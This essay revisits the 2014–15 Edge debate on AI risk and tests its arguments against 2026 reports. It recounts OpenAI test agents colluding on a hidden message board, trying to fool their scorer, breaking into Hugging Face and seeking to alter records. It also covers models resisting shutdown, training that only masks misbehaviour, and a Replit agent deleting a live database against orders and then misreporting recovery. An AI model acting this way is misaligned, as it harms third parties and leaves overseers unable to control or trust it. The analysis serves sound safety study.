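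Russell and Pinker disagreed less about the forecast than about the reasoning behind it. Russell didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because there would probably be early warnings. Pinker admitted that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. His remaining complaint was about wasted effort. If a tiny chance of extinction justifies any amount of worry, he said, people should also prepare for toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

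In the Future of Life Institute discussion, Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because it could learn something about its real objective from the correction. This removes the assumption behind goal content integrity, that the machine is certain its present goal is the right one. Russell acknowledged that the design could also fail, because a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

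Two years later, Pinker was still objecting to the idea of "an alpha-male lust for domination". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, asked him to imagine a copy of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster and discovers special relativity in a few hours. Pinker said that this would not speed up science a thousandfold, because somebody would still have to run the experiments, and that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". They argued mostly about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, and Aaronson left open whether his fast thinkers would want to prevent humans from enjoying their lives. Pinker concluded, much as Kelly had, that the real dangers of AI were particular ones, such as unemployment and fraud, and that people would deal with each by "a different combination of policies and patches", as they do with fires and drownings.

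### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning, so the incident is the best evidence so far on the question Pinker raised.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they were told to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data proving they had got in. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up and used a message board inside a system for installing software. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that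 an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they started looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

This supports Pinker's view of ambition, since the agents were trying to pass a test. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though one of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description. Some behaved like Pinker's bee. To help the others, they ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. A "recruiter" pressed one agent to take part by pointing out that it had no score left to lose.

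It supports Muehlhauser's point about means. Agents with an ordinary goal collected passwords, gained administrator rights over internal software, took over another customer's rented computing space and looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. They did this without an unlimited goal like the pi machine's. An agent with an impossible task scores nothing if it follows the rules, so any chance of success from breaking them is an improvement, and the limit on its goal no longer restrains it.

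Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the board's research was useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Pinker had found it absurd that an AI could be brilliant and still wreak havoc through a misunderstanding. These agents could break into a company but were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI wasn't checking the transcripts and they could have passed by handing in the flags they had on the first night.

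Kelly's reply holds up less well. His statement that makers had never regretted an AI's decision is out of date, and the scrutiny he counted on was missing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had already investigated an outage that the agents' activity caused on 4 July, replaced the software system and wiped the messages on an earlier board. New test runs began on the evening of 7 July, and agents were leaving one another messages again within about twenty hours. But nobody was locked out permanently. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved.

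The investigation was limited because OpenAI chose the dates and could redact the report, and the investigators relied heavily on AI models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The test was also unusual. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader cited an estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit as instructed, and argued that such a test invites cheating. Another pointed out that even in this test, one agent called the attack malicious and refused to join.

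Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, in other security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the causes were poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The last of these resembles, on a much smaller scale, what Muehlhauser and Russell described in 2014.

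### Correction by training

To correct a present-day model, engineers have to train it further and see whether its behaviour improves. They can't find the bad rule and change it in quite the way Kelly imagined. This matters more because, as *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* notes, models have sometimes resisted being shut down in experiments (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older Claude model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training material was conversations in which a person, rather than the AI,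 faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This material worked as well as about 28 times as much material made from dilemmas like those in the test.

This is good evidence for Kelly's belief that people can correct AI, and for his idea of teaching it ethics. Most of the effect came from the explanations, and to write them people first had to set down what they wanted in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given different documents could end up with different values even after identical training. So examples of good behaviour don't fully determine what a model learns, which is a version of Russell's problem with lists of objectives.

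The same experiments show that a correction can mislead the people who make it. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores, but Kutasov and colleagues found no improvement in separate audits. They call such training risky because it hides misbehaviour without removing much of it. After such training, one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a misbehaviour rate near zero on part of the test, but it misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. An engineer who followed Kelly's advice, changed the model and checked that the bad decision was gone could easily have believed the problem was solved.

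Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on finding out what happens inside models, was still cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking is also getting harder because the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigators relied on written reasoning to find out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

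## Replies that saw other dangers or called for ethical preparation

Pamela McCorduck, the historian of AI, agreed with Bostrom that the perils of smarter machines were as real as the benefits. In the paragraph MIRI quotes from her reply, she wanted people to work out what such machines should and shouldn't do, such as whether they should look after the frail elderly or decide whom to kill on the battlefield. She thought snap judgements, "no matter how heartfelt", wouldn't settle these questions. Ethicists, jurists, computer scientists, philosophers and others would have to study them slowly and keep revising their conclusions.

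### The slow inquiry

The care of old people shows why she expected it to be slow. If a robot reminds a man with early dementia to take his heart pills and he refuses, it could keep asking, tell his daughter or leave him alone. Somebody has to choose a policy before the robot goes on sale. Telling his daughter may protect his health but reduce his privacy, and the right choice may change as his memory gets worse.

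MIRI agreed with this paragraph more than with any other in the exchange, but its main worry was a different problem, that a very capable machine might pursue a goal nobody meant to give it. This could happen even if the ethicists and jurists agreed about every case. Conversely, engineers who could make a robot do exactly what they wanted would still have to decide what to do about the pills.

McCorduck was glad that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had spent five years on these ethical issues in a series of panels and planned to do more. She was presumably counting from the panel on long-term AI futures that Eric Horvitz, then the society's president, convened in 2008 and 2009. It had separate groups for long-term control, nearer-term disruption, and ethical and legal questions. In their interim report of August 2009,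 the chairs wrote that members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, but wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Most members were AI researchers, so the panel was not yet the mixed inquiry McCorduck had in mind.

McCorduck described something closer to it in January 2015, when Edge asked its contributors "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?" Edge received nearly 200 essays, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. In hers, *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, McCorduck (2015) welcomed AI100, a Stanford project that brings AI scientists together with philosophers, ethicists and legal scholars. Horvitz conceived the project with his wife Mary and had funded it to run for a century.

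A hundred years may be about right for questions whose answers keep changing. But McCorduck also thought that machines would probably exceed human intelligence in speed, breadth and depth, and she didn't say how much of the inquiry had to be finished before that happened. If the shorter forecasts made in 2026 are correct, it will happen about fifteen years into AI100's hundred.

### Deciding whom to kill

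Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for about a year when McCorduck replied to Lanier. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty". Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

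The inquiry has been slow, and armies have been free to develop the weapons in the meantime. McCorduck's idea of provisional answers also suits care robots better than weapons. If a care robot's policy on pills turns out badly, its maker can change it and most of the patients will benefit, but changing a weapon's policy can't help the people it has already shot.

Kelly's hope that teaching machines would make people clearer about their own ethics also applies to weapons, since writing rules for a weapon would at least expose gaps in those ethics. The laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who is surrendering. A man who drops his rifle and raises his hands is an easy case, but one who drops his rifle and runs towards a truck may be fleeing or going to fetch a machine gun. A human soldier has to judge, and a programmer who tries to write the rule will find out how much depends on that judgement.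 However, many current systems learn from examples instead of following written rules, and a system can learn from examples that people labelled inconsistently without anybody becoming clearer about what they believe.

Lanier's answer was to control the drones, regardless of who or what directs them. This avoids the question of criteria, but only for weapons that governments are willing to give up.

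### Machines out of their depth

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan also took part in the Edge exchange. In January 2015 he and Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, jointly answered Edge's question about thinking machines in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2015). They allowed that people may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machine intelligence, but wrote that people first need to worry about putting machines in charge of decisions that the machines "don't have the intelligence to make".

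Their main example is a program that approves small consumer loans. It looks through millions of past applications, all in the same format, and learns the patterns in those that turned out to be worth granting. No human could read so many or do as well. If a bank instead gives the program the loan histories of a few thousand businesses, it has far fewer cases to learn from, each more complicated, and its performance quickly deteriorates. It may still give an answer for every application, so the bank might not notice the problem until the businesses start to default. The bank may never learn about the sound businesses it refused, because a loan that nobody made has no repayment record. Lanier makes a similar complaint about the records that recommendation systems learn from.

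Even with consumer loans, the program's reasoning is hard to understand, so a refused customer can't find out what to change before applying again, and an executive who sees the program doing well in Britain can't tell whether it would do well in Brazil.

Bostrom's superintelligence is dangerous because it plans better than the people trying to control it, whereas the loan program is dangerous because the bank has given it more authority than its ability justifies. The bank can fix this by taking the authority back. Better technology may not fix it, since people tend to give a more capable machine harder decisions.

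A case from July 2025 fits this description closely. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent deleted his live database, with records of more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. The agent could write working software, but it was a poor judge of when to delete things, and it had the access to do so. Replit responded in part by separating development databases from live ones, which reduced the damage a bad decision could do, whether or not the agent's judgement improved.

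Kleinberg and Mullainathan hoped that people would learn when to trust a machine by dealing with it, much as one intelligent being learns about another. Mullainathan's later work suggests a difficulty. In 2025 he and three computer scientists, Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and Keyon Vafa, proposed the term "potemkin understanding" for a model that passes a test without understanding the concept, as Ludditus' *The Great AI Leap Forward* (2025) recounts. In one of their examples, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A person who can explain the scheme can usually find the rhyme, so the explanation is a good test of a person's understanding. The models in that research are old by the standards of late 2026, but the problem with the test is not specific to them. People learn whom to trust by dealing with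 other people, and machines can fail where people don't.

Mullainathan still thinks algorithms could dramatically improve important human decisions, Simison (2025) reports in *The AI Economist*. He has also used AI in his own economic research for more than a decade.

### Dyson's analog machines

George Dyson, a historian of technology, also took part. In his essay for Edge's January question, *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, Dyson (2015) argued that no individual deterministic machine will ever think as people do, because creative thought requires a machine that can make mistakes, abandon logic and learn. A deterministic machine always does the same thing when it starts in the same state with the same input. A non-deterministic network of these machines might be able to do what one alone cannot, and Dyson wrote that there was already at least one proof that such a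 network can learn to think, by which he presumably meant the brain.

He connected this with the difference between digital and analog devices. A digital device uses separate symbols such as ones and zeros, and an analog device uses continuously varying quantities such as voltage. Dyson observed that nature uses a digital code, DNA, to store information and correct errors, but not to control behaviour from one moment to the next. This is because a small change to a code can have a large effect. In binary, the number 100 is 1100100, and changing the first digit to zero turns it into 36. If a nerve signals the same number by firing 100 times, one missed pulse makes it 99. Large jumps can be useful in evolution, where failures die out over generations, but they would seriously handicap an animal trying to keep its balance.

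Dyson therefore thought that people should worry less about being controlled by digital computers and more about being controlled by analog ones. In a talk, *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019), he said that an analog control system has no program in which somebody can change a bit to get a different outcome, so people fool themselves when they assume that "there is somewhere a program that has control". If he was right, Kelly's plan to change the algorithms of any AI that makes bad decisions would not work on an analog system. Dyson also believed that people were already building very large analog computers out of digital machines, without anybody organising it.

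Dyson had anticipated the objection that today's AI runs on digital chips. In 2015 he wrote that the thinking machines might be analog processes running on digital parts. The audience in 2019 challenged his distinction between analog and digital. The computer designer Danny Hillis asked whether Dyson was making too much of it, and Dyson replied that he definitely was. Hillis saw the choice between the two as an engineering decision about how to deal with noise. The physicist Seth Lloyd added that Claude Shannon's theory of communication had settled the question in the 1940s. Although Dyson's continuum has infinitely many points, a continuous signal with noise and limited power and bandwidth can carry only a finite number of bits. For example, a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second. Rodney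 Brooks and Neil Gershenfeld, who had also replied to Lanier, were in the room. Brooks said that what matters is how a system is organised, and Gershenfeld agreed.

Brooks's view fits later AI better than Dyson's does. A language model is entirely digital, and making it non-deterministic turned out to be easy, since it usually chooses each next word using random numbers. Its abilities come from billions of numerical weights rather than rules written by programmers. Dyson could call this an analog process on digital parts. He would then be right about where the abilities would come from, but "analog" would mean little more than "not written as explicit rules". If he wouldn't call it analog, the mathematics that such models produced in 2026 is strong evidence against his view.

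Dyson was partly right about control, since engineers have to correct a model by training it. But because the model is digital, they can copy it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. They can then train the copies differently and give them all the same test, as Anthropic's researchers did in the experiments with ethical dilemmas. The OpenAI agents that organised the attack on Hugging Face among themselves are a better example of Dyson's networks.

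Dyson ends his essay by suggesting that a real AI would be intelligent enough not to reveal itself, and that faith would serve people better than proof. In 2019 he made such concealment a test of machine intelligence, but a machine with no intelligence would also pass. When the art historian Caroline Jones asked whether he meant faith that AI would be benign, he said no. He called himself more suspicious than Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had warned against handing such systems to corporations.

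### Church's hybrid brains

The geneticist George Church also took part. In an essay Edge published in January 2015, he described himself as a thinking machine "dangerously capable" of reprogramming itself and of stopping others from cutting off its power. He expected people to combine biological brains with electronics, partly because brains use about a thousandth as much energy as electronics at tasks such as recognising faces. He also thought copying a brain might be easier than understanding one, just as people used vaccines long before they knew how immune cells communicate. He asked whether a copy of a person should have a vote, and suggested that it might have to show that it behaves differently from existing individuals.

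Church suggested that hybrid brains might be likelier and safer than a leap to purely silicon ones, which would be unprecedented and would not have evolved. Pinker's reply to Lanier gives a reason to think hybrids would be less safe. If natural selection gave people their taste for domination, a machine built from a copied human brain would probably inherit it, while an engineer starting from scratch could leave it out. Church's opening joke raises the same problem for his suggestion, since evolved brains already resist being switched off.

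### The unpaid contributors

Peter Diamandis, D.A. Wallach, Stuart Kauffman, Lawrence Krauss, Robert Provine and Kai Krause also took part in the exchange.

Lanier had said that his argument became serious when it reached the translators who supply the data without pay. Kelly's reply on The Technium doesn't mention these translators, and neither do the passages that MIRI quotes from Smolin, Pinker and McCorduck. Kelly took Lanier's "main peeve" to be the confusion over what the term AI means.

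Rick Searle, who was writing outside the Reality Club, did take up the point on Utopia or Dystopia two weeks after the talk. He described digital assistants as human intelligence that had "suddenly disappeared from the books". He objected to a proposal, which he attributed to Bill Gates, to abolish payroll taxes and the minimum wage so that employers would keep hiring people instead of machines. He thought the proposal wrongly assumed that human intelligence was becoming superfluous, when companies had captured it and repackaged it as AI. He feared that the result would be a weaker middle class and a return to oligarchy.

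In her January essay, McCorduck wondered how people without jobs would pay for the goods that robots make. Her question concerns people whom machines have replaced, while Lanier was talking about people whose work the machines still use. Translators would benefit from being paid for their examples, but a factory worker whose employer no longer needs any human contribution would not. Kleinberg and Mullainathan came closer to Lanier's problem when they wrote that the loan program draws its power from a huge number of past cases, though they didn't ask whether anybody should be paid for those cases.
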